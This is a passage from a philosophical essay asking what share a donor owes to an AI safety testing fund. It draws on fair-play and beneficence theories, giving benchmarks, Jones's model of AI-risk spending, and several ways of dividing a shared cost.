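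The 10,000 people who could pay for the testing fund have never made a decision together. If the reasonable plans include both an equal split and a levy on companies that costs Ruth nothing, Schroeder's view doesn't determine how much she should pay. It mostly implies that she should help get a plan agreed.

Schroeder also admits not having shown that groups have a duty of beneficence. If someone's need is enough to create a duty to help, then individuals have that duty too, and adding a lighter group duty doesn't remove the heavier personal one. Schroeder would rather base the group's duty on harm it caused or failed to prevent, or on responsibilities it accepted, though a duty with that basis is no longer quite beneficence. That basis could work for a country whose companies build dangerous models, but it works less well for 10,000 people who have only their salaries in common.

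### Fair play among people who benefit

The other argument for fair shares starts from the principle of fair play, also called the principle of fairness, rather than from need. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same from others who have benefited. Philosophers have mostly used this principle to explain why citizens should obey the law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* entry describes. Vanderheiden (2016), in *Climate Change and Free Riding*, modifies it to argue that people who enjoy a stable climate should contribute their fair share to maintaining it.

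*Moral Free Riding* (Cullity, 1995) uses an example to show what is wrong with giving less than a fair share. A town runs its buses on an honour system, and one passenger rides without paying. This might not harm anyone, since the bus would have run anyway. But she gives herself a free ride that depends on other passengers paying.

People owe a duty of fair play to those who have already contributed, so it is more like a debt than charity. The $4,200 Ruth gave to other causes doesn't fulfill this duty, just as it wouldn't excuse her from paying a bus fare. The duty also arises only once somebody is producing the good. If nobody has paid for testing, nobody is free riding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about public goods in general. A duty of beneficence, by contrast, could exist before anyone had given anything.

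### Benefits that nobody asked for

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Hart's principle would let people put others in debt by forcing benefits on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* entry describes his best-known example. Some neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people one day to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. After 138 days, it is your turn. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick says you do not owe them a day of your time.

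This is a problem for a testing fund, which publishes its tools without asking anyone whether they want them. John Rawls's 1971 version of the principle avoids the objection by applying only to people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just institution or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers. But people can't refuse many of the most important public goods, such as national defence. The philosopher A. John Simmons allows that people can still accept such a good, rather than merely receive it, if they think it is worth what they would have to contribute and know that it comes from a cooperative scheme. A developer who runs the fund's tools every day, knowing that donors pay for them, has probably accepted a benefit, while someone who is a little safer because the tools caught a dangerous fault has only received one.

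The political theorist George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, thinks people owe a contribution to a good they never accepted when it is worth what each person has to contribute, the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly, and people need the good for a satisfactory life. Nozick's broadcasts don't meet the last condition, because people can live satisfactory lives without them.

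Klosko's *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) compares public radio with national defence. A station asks listeners for $10 a month, but some of them might reasonably think it isn't worth that much, and they could live without it. In the defence example, a country calls Alicia up for two years of military service, but she would rather make documentaries about the army. Klosko says she must serve, because if everyone chose their own contribution, the country might end up without a defence, which people can't do without. He expects people to disagree about what counts as a fair contribution and to overrate their own, so he wants democratic votes to settle the question.

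Simmons replies that Klosko's account isn't really a theory of fairness, because it relies on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods. If Simmons is right, fair play becomes something like beneficence whenever nobody asked for the good. But unlike fair play, a duty to help supply essential goods doesn't explain why people who contributed have a special complaint against those who didn't.

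People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe will say testing is like national defence. Many others don't expect one, and no democratic vote has set the payment at $1,000. On Klosko's view, the fund could probably expect the people it benefits to give something in return, but couldn't insist on a particular sum.

Cullity also thinks people can owe something for benefits they didn't ask for, but he doesn't require the benefit to be essential. In one of his examples, elves repair his shoes overnight and leave him a bill. In another, everyone who fishes on a lake agrees to stop polluting it and help pay to clean it up, except one fisherman, who says he never asked for a cleaner lake. Cullity thinks he may refuse to pay the elves but the fisherman is being unfair. Practically everyone would be worse off if people had to pay for every useful service they hadn't ordered, whereas everyone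 who fishes on a lake would gain if they all had to help keep it clean.

Cullity turns this into a principle with three conditions. Refusing to pay one's part is unfair if:

1. the person gains from the scheme overall, even after paying;
2. treating all similar demands as binding would not make practically everyone worse off; and
3. the person isn't refusing because of a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

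His defence of the principle starts from the fare dodger. She acts wrongly because she lets herself off paying for something that is worth the price and that she has only because others pay. The fisherman does the same. Choosing to get on the bus does not make her behaviour worse than the fisherman's, because the passengers who paid chose to get on too.

The first condition excuses people who gain too little. Cullity's example is a poor resident who would rather have ordinary pavements than pay for immaculate ones. Similarly, someone who gets a $300 benefit from testing isn't free riding if he refuses to pay $1,000.

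The second condition is harder for the fund to meet. If it can bill everyone who benefits from its free tools, it seems anyone who writes free software can do the same, which is the same problem as in the elves example. The fund would have to explain why it is different. A better comparison for it might be a village that builds a fence to keep out tigers. The fence protects everyone or no one, so the villagers can't each decide separately whether to buy protection. Testing that prevents large accidents is like the fence, while testing that mainly saves developers time is closer to the shoe repairs.

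### Who has to pay

On the argument that beneficence is a joint task, everyone who can help should share the cost, whereas on the fair-play argument, everyone who benefits enough should.

| Person | Share as part of a joint task? | Share under fair play? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who can afford to give and is safer because of the tools | Yes | Yes, if the tools are worth more to her than her share |
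| A wealthy donor who is dying and will gain nothing from the tools | Yes | No |
| A developer on a low income who depends on the tools | Perhaps nothing | Yes, if the tools are worth more to her than her share |

The amount also depends on the number of payers. Ruth's $1,000 share assumes 10,000 payers. If the people who benefit pay instead, an equal share is $200 with 50,000 beneficiaries and $4,000 with 2,500. Whether shares should be equal depends on the division key.

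People who are not yet born may gain more from AI safety than anyone alive today, but they can't pay for it now. This is one reason not to rely only on fair play, the principle that those who benefit from a shared good should help pay for it.

### From all giving to one fund

Murphy's principle limits a person's total sacrifice for others, not just what she gives to one cause. His limit therefore works like L in the formula for a cumulative limit, except that its size is based on full compliance. *Give Till It Hurts?* describes it as the sacrifice that would be best if everyone else also made the best sacrifice. Ruth's $4,200 counts towards this limit, although it doesn't count towards her $1,000 share of the fund.

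Suppose full compliance across all good causes would cost someone on Ruth's income $6,000 a year. She has $1,800 left to give, and under Murphy's principle she should use it wherever it does the most good. She therefore owes the testing fund $1,800 if the money does the most good there, and nothing if it would do more good at a malaria charity. She would owe the fund $1,000 only by coincidence.

We need another argument to show that someone should give a share to one particular fund. One possible argument is that if everyone gave what they should, people would spread their giving across many causes, and Ruth would give $1,000 to testing. But it doesn't follow that she should give $1,000 to testing now, because other people's failure to give may have left some causes much shorter of money than others, and her gift might do more good for those causes.

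Ruth would have a better reason to pay her part if a group of donors had agreed to divide up responsibility for different causes and had assigned testing to these 10,000 people. That reason would hold even if she would have chosen another cause. But somebody would have to make such a plan first.

Fair play is the best argument for asking people who already use the tools to contribute. They owe something to those who pay for the tools, even if a malaria charity could do more good with the money. This argument applies to the 6,000 people who use the tools and pay nothing, as long as the tools are worth more than $1,000 to each of them and the fund's request is more like the fence than the shoe repairs. It doesn't apply to someone who could easily afford to help but gains nothing from testing.

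### How large a fair share can be

A fair share can be large, though it may sound modest, partly because Singer's example was a gift of £5. An equal share would be $20,000 if the fund needed $200 million instead of $10 million, or if it still needed $10 million but only 500 people could pay.

Murphy's condition doesn't prevent extreme demands, because it only compares what people owe with what they would owe if everyone complied. In Mogensen's savings model, for example, everyone complies and the burden is still extreme. Murphy accepts that his principle would require him to expose himself to a lethal dose of radiation if a nuclear explosion would otherwise kill everyone, including him. Schroeder also allows that morality can sometimes demand extreme sacrifices, and suspects that any reasonable plan for feeding the hungry would require most people in rich countries to give far more than they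 do now.

Full compliance doesn't guarantee equal sacrifices either. Murphy's dissertation, *Fair Morality*, notes that some principles of beneficence would still demand more from people with unusual abilities, and counts this as another source of unfairness. Ruth might only have to write a cheque, while one of the few researchers who can find dangerous faults in AI models might have to give up the career she wanted.

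## Setting the figure for a limit or a share

Ruth's $5,000 limit and the testing fund's $10 million budget are both made up. In real life, someone who sets a limit on their giving has to say why it isn't twice as high. Someone who wants to pay a fair share has to know the total cost of the job and how to split it.

### How much of a life to protect

Cullity's argument that people may keep whatever others would have a duty to help them keep also gives a rough way to find a figure. Ruth could go through her spending and ask whether each item is important enough that someone who could help her keep it ought to do so. Suppose she spends $8,000 a year on visiting her sister abroad and learning the violin, and another $9,000 on better hotels and on replacing her car more often than she needs to. The visits and the violin lessons probably pass this test, but the hotels and the car probably don't,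 so her limit would be about $9,000 a year. Brand-Ballard reports that Cullity expects people to do more than most do now.

But the answer depends heavily on how much of a burden the favour would be for the other person. If Ruth left a hotel voucher on a café table, someone sitting nearby should tell her, because it takes two seconds, but nobody should spend a weekend recovering it for her. As the favours we imagine go from effortless to very burdensome, the test goes from protecting nearly everything she enjoys to protecting very little. Cullity restricts the test to important goods, which helps, but then Ruth needs to know which goods are important before she can use it.

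The philosopher Richard Miller leaves that judgement largely to the giver. *Miller's Tale* (Slater 2021) sets out his Principle of Sympathy, which applies to a person's general readiness to help rather than to individual gifts. People should be concerned enough about others' needs that acting on any greater concern would create a significant risk of making their own lives worse, but they need not be more concerned than that. Settling for a slightly worse version of something doesn't make a person's life worse, but giving up a worthwhile goal they identify with does. Miller counts developing a sophisticated appreciation of music and broadening one's tastes in food as such goals.

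Miller's principle is generous to people with expensive goals. Miller accepts this in the case of Louis, a character he takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Louis's life revolves around extremely refined food and drink, and he may keep the money he needs for them even though nobody else has to help him get them. Cullity's test would probably be stricter, because Louis can't cite his tastes as a reason not to give if nobody has a duty to help him keep them up. Slater adds the case of Leona Helmsley, a billionaire famous for being mean. If she enjoyed being mean and saw it as part of who she was, becoming generous would have made her life worse, so Miller's principle wouldn't require it.

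Slater also points out that Miller doesn't say what a worse life is being compared with. Noah, who has a modest income, gives away 10% of it and loves whisky. If he stopped giving, he could buy another good bottle every month and broaden his palate. So if the comparison is with a life of giving nothing, he may already give more than the principle requires. If the comparison is with the life a person expected to have, the principle is harsh on poor people who do surprisingly well, since they could give away most of their gains and still be no worse off than they expected. Two people on Ruth's salary could then have very different limits because one grew up expecting $40,000 a year and the other $200,000.

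Brad Hooker looks instead for a limit that would work as a public rule. He is a rule-consequentialist, so he judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, he says that people should help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to a significant amount over time: "The cost to the agents is to be assessed aggregately, not iteratively." He admits that "significant" is vague.

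Hooker's rules also require people to prevent disasters, as donors to AI safety hope to do. Without a limit, that requirement could be as demanding as the Extreme Demand. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes Hooker's conclusion that the rule needs "some kind of line," even if stopping there seems mean. On a separate puzzle about Hooker's rules, Woollard argues that the best rules wouldn't contain a precise number and that this counts in the theory's favour. The same may well be true of giving, because a rule with an exact figure for every income would be hard to teach and follow.

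Hooker's approach needs more information than it seems to. To find the best rule for nearly everyone to accept, we have to know roughly how much needs doing and how many people could help, just as we do to work out a fair share. To apply Cullity's or Miller's approach, Ruth only has to look at her own life.

### Ten percent and other public benchmarks

Turning any of these principles into a dollar amount takes a lot of further judgement, so many people use a public benchmark. The best known is 10% of income. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to charities it considers effective, asks them to pledge at least a tenth of their income until they retire. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* lists 11,222 people from 118 countries who have done so. A tenth of Ruth's income is $10,000, which is twice her limit.

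Giving What We Can's *Why is the 10% Pledge 10%?* justifies the figure without deriving it from a theory. It says that a tenth is a significant part of someone's income but within reach of most people in wealthy countries, and that it recalls the Jewish and Christian tradition of tithing. Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, finds this strange in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how people can do the most good. Its members argue at length about which charity to support but have said relatively little about how much to give. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its leading figures, concedes that 10% is in a sense "totally arbitrary", but defends it as a round number that people can manage and that is much more than they would otherwise give.

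One possible defence of a low figure is that asking for more would put people off. Berg thinks there is little good evidence either way. The philosopher Ben Sachs argues that most people fall only slightly short of their commitments, so asking for more could raise more. But his main evidence is an experiment in which people cheated slightly on a test for small payments, and Berg doubts that we can learn much from this about a demanding lifelong commitment.

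A more basic problem with using the pledge as a cumulative limit is that it is a minimum, and many members give more. Someone who stops at 10% and says they have done all they had to needs an argument that nobody on their income owes more, and the pledge doesn't supply one.

Singer has proposed a scale of giving with rates that rise with income. In the appendix to *The Life You Can Save* (2022), he asks Americans who earn over $40,000 to give 1% of their first $81,000, 5% of the next $59,000 and 10% of the next $180,000. The rates continue to rise, up to 50% of any income above $53 million. Each rate applies only to the income within its band, as in a tax system. If the rates applied to the whole income, someone who got a raise from $139,000 to $140,000 would have to give 10% instead of 5% and end up about $6,000 worse off.

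On this scale, Ruth would give $810 + $950 = $1,760. Someone who earns $1 million would give $149,760, or about 15%. Singer calculates from 2016 tax data that the richer half of American taxpayers would give about $618 billion a year, which he thinks would be enough to end large-scale extreme poverty.

Singer's scale sets far lower amounts than his own principle requires, because he chose the rates by what people could give without great hardship. It also covers only extreme poverty, so Ruth can't treat $1,760 as a limit on all her giving unless she has reason to think extreme poverty is the only cause she should give to.

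### What counts towards the total

Ruth also needs to know what to add up. Giving What We Can has strict, detailed rules on this. Its *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?* says unpaid time doesn't count, because the idea of the pledge is to give up part of one's income.

Taking a lower salary counts as giving only in special cases, according to staff guidance in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, a discussion thread hosted by Adams. If a charity offers an employee $100,000 and she asks for only $90,000, the other $10,000 counts as long as she could still have it if she changed her mind and she thinks the charity is the best place for it. If she turned down a $200,000 salary elsewhere to take the job, none of the difference counts. One staff member gave up about 30% of a corporate salary to join Giving What We Can and still donates at least 10% of the lower one.

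The staff want clear rules and don't want people to have to estimate what they would have earned in another career. Those are good reasons for a public pledge but not for a moral limit, which is supposed to protect the giver's own life. A pay cut can affect that life just as much as a gift. If Ruth took her $100,000 job instead of one at $130,000 because it lets her work on AI safety, she could say she exceeds her $5,000 limit every year before donating anything.

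That is only plausible if the lower salary really is a sacrifice. If she finds the work more interesting and would have taken it anyway, she hasn't lost much. The same is true of time. Ruth works 2,000 hours a year and so earns $50 an hour. At that rate, 100 unpaid hours of testing AI models would be worth $5,000 in wages. But if she would otherwise have spent those evenings on a similar project for fun, she gives up very little. Nobody else can easily check how much she gave up, and she has an obvious motive to exaggerate it. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that losses to the recipient and to ideals matter too, as well as losses to the helper, which complicates the sum further.

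Ruth's 100 hours count toward her fair share at what the testing fund would have paid someone for them, however enjoyable or exhausting she found the work. If the fund would have paid $5,000, she has contributed five times her $1,000 share, but if it had no use for the hours, she has contributed nothing.

Tax makes a similar difference. Giving What We Can's *How do pledge members calculate income* recommends counting pre-tax income if donations are tax-deductible and allows using after-tax income if they aren't. Suppose Ruth's share is $1,000, and giving it to the fund reduces her tax bill by $240. The gift covers her full share but uses only $760 of her limit.

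Gifts to other causes count towards a limit on beneficence only if they are meant to help people in need. A donation that gets Ruth priority booking at the opera is partly a purchase. The pledge is stricter and counts only gifts to organisations the donor sincerely believes are the most effective.

The Giving What We Can pledge is for a lifetime, so people can give less in a bad year and make up for it later. They can also pledge a percentage of their wealth, and Giving What We Can suggests 2.5%. Pledging wealth makes sense for a retired person with $5 million in the bank and hardly any income, who would owe almost nothing under a rule based on income alone.

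A lifetime total doesn't specify when to give, which matters for AI safety because the danger may peak soon. Ruth could give 40 years' worth of tithes in the next ten years and then stop, or wait to give until the money could no longer do any good. Either would satisfy a lifetime limit, so she needs another reason to give early.

### What AI safety should cost in total

Calculating a fair share requires a total cost and a rule for dividing it among contributors. A fund that publishes a budget has already set the total for its own work. AI safety as a whole has no budget, so someone has to estimate how much would be worth spending on it.

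The best-known attempt to set a figure is the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

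In Jones's model, one person represents everyone and divides their income between consumption and safety. An AI catastrophe that kills everybody either happens at the end of a fixed period or doesn't happen at all. If total spending on safety is x, the probability of the catastrophe is

*(1 − φ)δ + φδ × e^(−αx)*

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that money could remove, and α measures how effective the money is. With no spending, the risk is δ. With unlimited spending, it falls to (1 − φ)δ. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and the person should keep spending until the next dollar would be worth more as consumption.

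In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that money could remove half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

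The result changes a lot with the inputs. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if future people count as much as one more generation the size of today's population. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it.

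Nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk, so Jones let the effectiveness of spending vary from 0% to 99%. The 8.1% average reflects that choice as much as any evidence. Each run also assumes that the person knows the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending. The best policy for someone who doesn't know them could be quite different from the average across runs.

The baseline result also seems wrong. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to treat ten years of spending as a single year's sacrifice. If we count all ten years, the baseline assumptions don't justify spending anything. The initial risk would have to be about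 10% instead of 1% to justify spending 15.8% of GDP. If the risk stayed at 1% but future people counted for as much as in Jones's example, the model would justify spending a little under 3% of GDP.

That doesn't make a large total unreasonable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for a large total does depend more on believing such estimates, or on caring about future people, than Jones suggests. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he still recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

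Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also arrives at a very large figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. But the paper compares a risky future with one in which the payments make AI completely safe, so its figure is the most that complete safety would be worth. Useful safety research could cost much less, and research may not be able to make AI completely safe at any price.

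Ruth's share depends heavily on the total chosen. If everyone paid the same percentage of their income, she would owe roughly $1,000 a year towards a total of 1% of GDP and $15,800 towards Jones's baseline. Giving What We Can lists $1.5 billion as enough to "dramatically increase" funding for AI safety. If Americans paid for that in proportion to income, Ruth's share would be about $5.

### From a third of research budgets to shares of computing power

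Another approach is to tie safety spending to what developers spend on AI, instead of setting a total. Gan (2026) gives two early examples in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to making superintelligent AI safe. In 2023 and 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

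Under a rule like that, safety spending grows whenever research spending does, and nobody has to know the right total. But a third of a small budget may be too little, and safety researchers may not be able to use a third of a huge one. The rule's effect also depends on what a company counts as safety research, which Gan notes is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

By 2026, the debate had moved on to how developers divide their computing power. The AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for transparent safety research, along with a ceiling on monthly risk. The Institute for Progress proposed that if AI systems start to automate AI research and pass a set danger threshold, policymakers should encourage companies to shift resources from the dangerous research into making it safer or into putting existing AI to wider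 use. Regulators can at least count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one.

A precise percentage doesn't determine which uses of computing power shrink to make room for safety. Gan's model starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Suppose a rule requires it to devote a third of its research computing (development plus safety) to safety. The laboratory could comply by keeping customers at 45% and cutting development to about 37%, which would raise safety to 18%. It could also comply by keeping development at 50% and cutting customers to 25%, which would raise safety to 25%.

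Gan compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from development, by how much risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers. Taking it from customers loses them some service immediately. Taking it from development delays both better models and the computing power that customers could have once development is finished. If customers could then use more than about 63.5% of the laboratory's computing power, taking the extra safety computing from them now loses them less service for the same reduction in risk. Otherwise, some should come from development too. Using one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that taking it from development loses customers less service for the same reduction in risk.

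Those percentages depend on an imagined scenario and aren't forecasts. They also don't show what would be fair, since a cheap way to pay for safety could still put the burden on customers who did nothing to create the danger.

### Four ways to split the same bill

Most arguments about fairness concern the division key. Suppose Ruth, Dana and Victor together need to pay $12,000 for a set of tests. Ruth earns $100,000. Dana is a freelance developer who earns $40,000 and uses the tests every day. Dana's software creates 5% of the risk that the tests are meant to reduce. Victor earns $260,000 from a company that trains powerful models and creates the other 95%.

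| Division key | Dana | Ruth | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Same percentage of income | $1,200 | $3,000 | $7,800 |
| In proportion to Singer's scale | $270 | $1,180 | $10,550 |
| Benefit (Lindahl prices) | $6,000 | $2,400 | $3,600 |
| Responsibility for the risk | $600 | $0 | $11,400 |

**Equal shares** need the least information, since the group only has to count its members. They work well when people are in similar circumstances, like the 10,000 potential donors to the testing fund. But an equal share would cost Dana 10% of her income and Victor only 1.5% of his.

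**Ability to pay** can mean the same percentage of income for everyone or a higher percentage for the rich. The argument for it is that $1,000 matters much more to Dana than to Victor, so equal payments aren't equal sacrifices. A flat percentage doesn't fully correct for this, because 3% of a small income may still hurt more than 3% of a large one. Singer's scale goes further, and under it Victor would pay nearly 40 times as much as Dana. Basing payments on income requires knowing what everyone earns, which governments usually do and charities usually don't.

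**Benefit** is harder to measure. In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described a way to charge people according to how much they value a public good. Suppose the tests come in rounds that cost $1,200 each, and each extra round is worth a little less than the previous one. Round n is worth

- 1,100 − 50n dollars to Dana
- 440 − 20n dollars to Ruth
- 660 − 30n dollars to Victor.

All three benefit from every round, so they should keep buying rounds until the next one would be worth less to them together than it costs. The tenth round is worth $600 to Dana, $240 to Ruth and $360 to Victor, which adds up to the $1,200 it costs. Each person pays that amount, called their Lindahl price, for each of the ten rounds, and at that price each would want exactly ten.

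Lindahl's method therefore gives the total as well as the shares. It also ensures that nobody in the example pays more than the tests are worth to them. Under equal shares, Ruth would pay $4,000 for ten rounds that are worth $3,300 to her. On Cullity's account of free riding, she could refuse without being unfair to anyone.

But people have a strong reason to lie about how much they benefit. Suppose Dana claims to value every round at half its real worth to her. The group then buys only six rounds, and her price falls to $400. She pays $2,400 for tests worth $5,550 to her, so she gains $3,150 instead of the $2,250 she would have gained by telling the truth. Everyone else gets four fewer rounds. This is the free rider problem again, and it is why Lindahl prices are more useful for judging a split than for collecting money.

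Even honest answers might not give a fair result. Rich people can usually pay more for the same reduction in risk, so their answers partly reflect their wealth. The method can also charge people more simply because they are in more danger. And, like fair play, it leaves out people who aren't born yet.

**Responsibility** puts most of the cost on Victor, on the principle that people should pay to control dangers they create. This is a different kind of duty from beneficence. It doesn't help if the people responsible refuse to pay, or if nobody can agree on who they are. For example, much of the risk may come from companies that copy Victor's methods, and it isn't obvious how much of that is his fault.

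A practical version is to tax something that roughly rises with the danger. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and spend the money on safety research. Chips are fairly easy to count, so nobody would have to measure each company's contribution to the risk. But the tax would also fall on hospitals and safety researchers who use the same chips, and AI companies could pass some of it on to customers like Dana.

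### Which figure is easier to defend

Setting a limit takes much less information than setting a share. Ruth can set one without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is, what it would cost to prevent or what anyone else earns. The figures for her own giving are also fairly close together. Singer's scale gives $1,760 for poverty alone, the review of her spending gave about $9,000, and a tenth of her income is $10,000. Her proportional share for AI safety as a whole could be anywhere from $5 to $15,800. At the top of that range, she would give more to this one problem than any of those three amounts.

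A single project with a budget is different. The testing fund needs $10 million, and Ruth can't change that by deciding that her hotels matter to her. If the 10,000 people who could pay have similar incomes, benefits and responsibility, all the keys give her roughly the same share, about $1,000. That share is then much less arbitrary than a $5,000 limit, because other people can check the numbers.

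This advantage shrinks when the payers are as different as Dana, Ruth and Victor. Dana does best under Singer's scale, Ruth under responsibility and Victor under Lindahl prices, and each could make a reasonable case for the key that suits them. They would probably find it easier to agree on a key before they knew what each would have to pay.

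## Whether to give more when others give less

Even if the 10,000 people who could pay for the testing fund agreed on how to divide the cost, some might still keep their money. The fair-share view and its rivals differ most on what the others would then owe. Philosophers usually test these views with a small case. Two strangers, a man and a woman, reach a pond where two children are drowning. Each could easily save one child, and either could save both with some extra effort. The man walks away. The woman pulls out the first child and still has time to go back for the second.

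Almost everyone thinks she should go back for the second child. On Singer's view, she has the same reason as she did the first time, because a child will die and she can easily prevent it. People who think she owes only a fair share must either say that she may leave, which sounds terrible, or explain why she must save the second child even though Ruth may stop at $1,000.

### The case against taking up the slack

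L. Jonathan Cohen, who came up with the desert island example, argued in 1981 that Singer is wrong about responsibility. *Cohen on responsibility* (2013), a teaching handout, sets out his argument. Some relations carry along a chain, so if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. Parenthood doesn't, since your parent's parent isn't your parent, and Cohen thinks letting things happen doesn't either. If Ruth lets her colleague let someone die, it doesn't follow that Ruth let that person die, so on his view she isn't responsible for making up what her colleague fails to give.

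That would be a good reply to someone who blamed Ruth for not making her colleague pay. But the woman at the pond can reach the second child herself. If she leaves, she directly lets the child drown, with no chain involved. Ruth is in the same position if her extra $1,500 would buy useful testing.

Cohen also worried that people would be tempted to leave the giving to others. In a passage quoted in Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), he imagines someone who is inclined to give but reasons that "those with tenderer consciences" will make up the difference if he doesn't. Finley replies that this confuses what we can predict others will do with what we can require of them. The man at the pond may predict that the woman will save both children, but he still acts wrongly by leaving her the rescue that was his to do. Finley admits that this may not answer the psychological worry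 that more people will hold back if they know others will cover for them. Only evidence about how people behave could settle how many would.

Murphy thinks it's unfair to have to do other people's share, and his compliance condition lets the woman leave after one rescue. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska report in *Partial Compliance Theory* that he doesn't insist on this, because he thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to recurring ones. He can therefore say the woman should save the second child without raising Ruth's share of a bill that comes every year. But it's hard to see why recurrence should matter so much, since the child in the tenth pond is in as much danger as the child in the first.

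### Whose job the remaining rescues are

The political theorist David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, asks what justice requires when a group could prevent some harm, each member knows their fair share, and some choose not to do it. He gives his fullest answer in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* (2020), using a case where five people could each rescue one of five victims, but four of them turn away. Miller says the fifth has a duty of justice to rescue one victim, meaning a duty that the victim can claim as a right and that other people may enforce. In his view, the duties that the other four abandoned don't pass to the fifth.

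Miller compares this to a debt. Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it, so each owes her half the cost of the repair. If Ben refuses to pay, Charles doesn't then owe her the whole amount. He bases this on the view that principles of justice specify what people should do on the assumption that others will follow them too.

Four people will die if the fifth rescuer goes home, which is much worse than an unpaid repair bill. Miller agrees, and says the fifth rescuer has a very strong reason to save them and often a humanitarian duty to do so. But Miller thinks that nobody may normally enforce that duty, and that the victims can't say the fifth rescuer wronged them by leaving. If they could, they would have as much reason to sue the one person who helped as the four who didn't. Miller finds that repugnant, because saving those four victims was the others' job.

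For example, I see someone struggling in the sea and tell the lifeguard, who says he'll deal with it once he has finished his beer and sandwich. I swim out and save the bather myself. I would have had the right to force the lifeguard to go, if I had been able to, but he had no right to force me.

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who try to reform unjust institutions. Suppose 70% of a university's staff do their part in a reform that the students are owed, and the other 30% don't. The students have a complaint against the university and the 30%, but not against the 70% for failing to do more. It would be different if covering for absent colleagues were part of everyone's job. Similarly, if Ruth had joined a group of donors who promised to cover for each other, she would owe them the extra money. Without a promise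 or role like that, Valentini thinks any duty to make up for what others fail to do is one of beneficence.

But Ruth's question was about beneficence. Miller and Valentini give her good reasons to say that nobody may force her to pay $2,500 and that the people who would benefit can't demand it from her, but neither gives her a reason to think that $1,000 is all she ought to give.

### The case for taking up the slack

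Kugelberg and Stemplowska start with ten adults and ten drowning children. Any one of the adults could save all ten children. Suppose a tree falls and blocks nine of the adults from reaching the shore. The tenth should save all ten children, provided the sacrifice required of her is reasonable. Now suppose the nine choose to leave instead. The children are in the same danger and the rescue requires the same sacrifice, so it seems she should still save all ten.

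Miller would say that this treats the nine like trees, when they are moral agents who could have helped and are responsible for what they did. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we don't usually refuse to help victims of wrongdoing on the grounds that somebody else is responsible. If a man uses a rabid dog to infect five people, and five others are infected by a rabid dog by accident, a hospital should give all ten the same chance of treatment. Even if the nine adults are entirely to blame, that doesn't change what the tenth should do next.

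*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* adds that fairness itself seems to favour the people in need. When others fail to give, either the remaining givers pay somewhat more than they should have to, or people in need suffer much more than they should. An impartial spectator who cared about everyone would surely choose for the givers to pay more.

A reader's comment under the post raises a problem with how Murphy's rule handles wrongdoing. If everyone in Nazi Germany had done what they should, Hitler would have given up his plans and nobody would have had to take risks to stop him. So Murphy's rule seems to imply that ordinary Germans had no duty to take risks to prevent the Holocaust, which is very hard to believe. AI safety has a milder version of this problem. If every developer took proper care, the testing fund might need only $2 million, and Ruth's share under full compliance would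 be $200. Murphy could count only whether other donors comply, but then he would have to explain why Ruth must make up for careless developers and not for stingy donors.

Cullity uses the fair-share view's own idea of a shared task to argue against it. According to Brand-Ballard, the argument is that when many people drop out of a joint effort, those who remain should form a new one and divide the remaining work fairly among themselves. At the pond, the woman becomes a group of one, and her fair share is now to save two children. The testing fund's 4,000 donors become a new group, and each owes $2,500.

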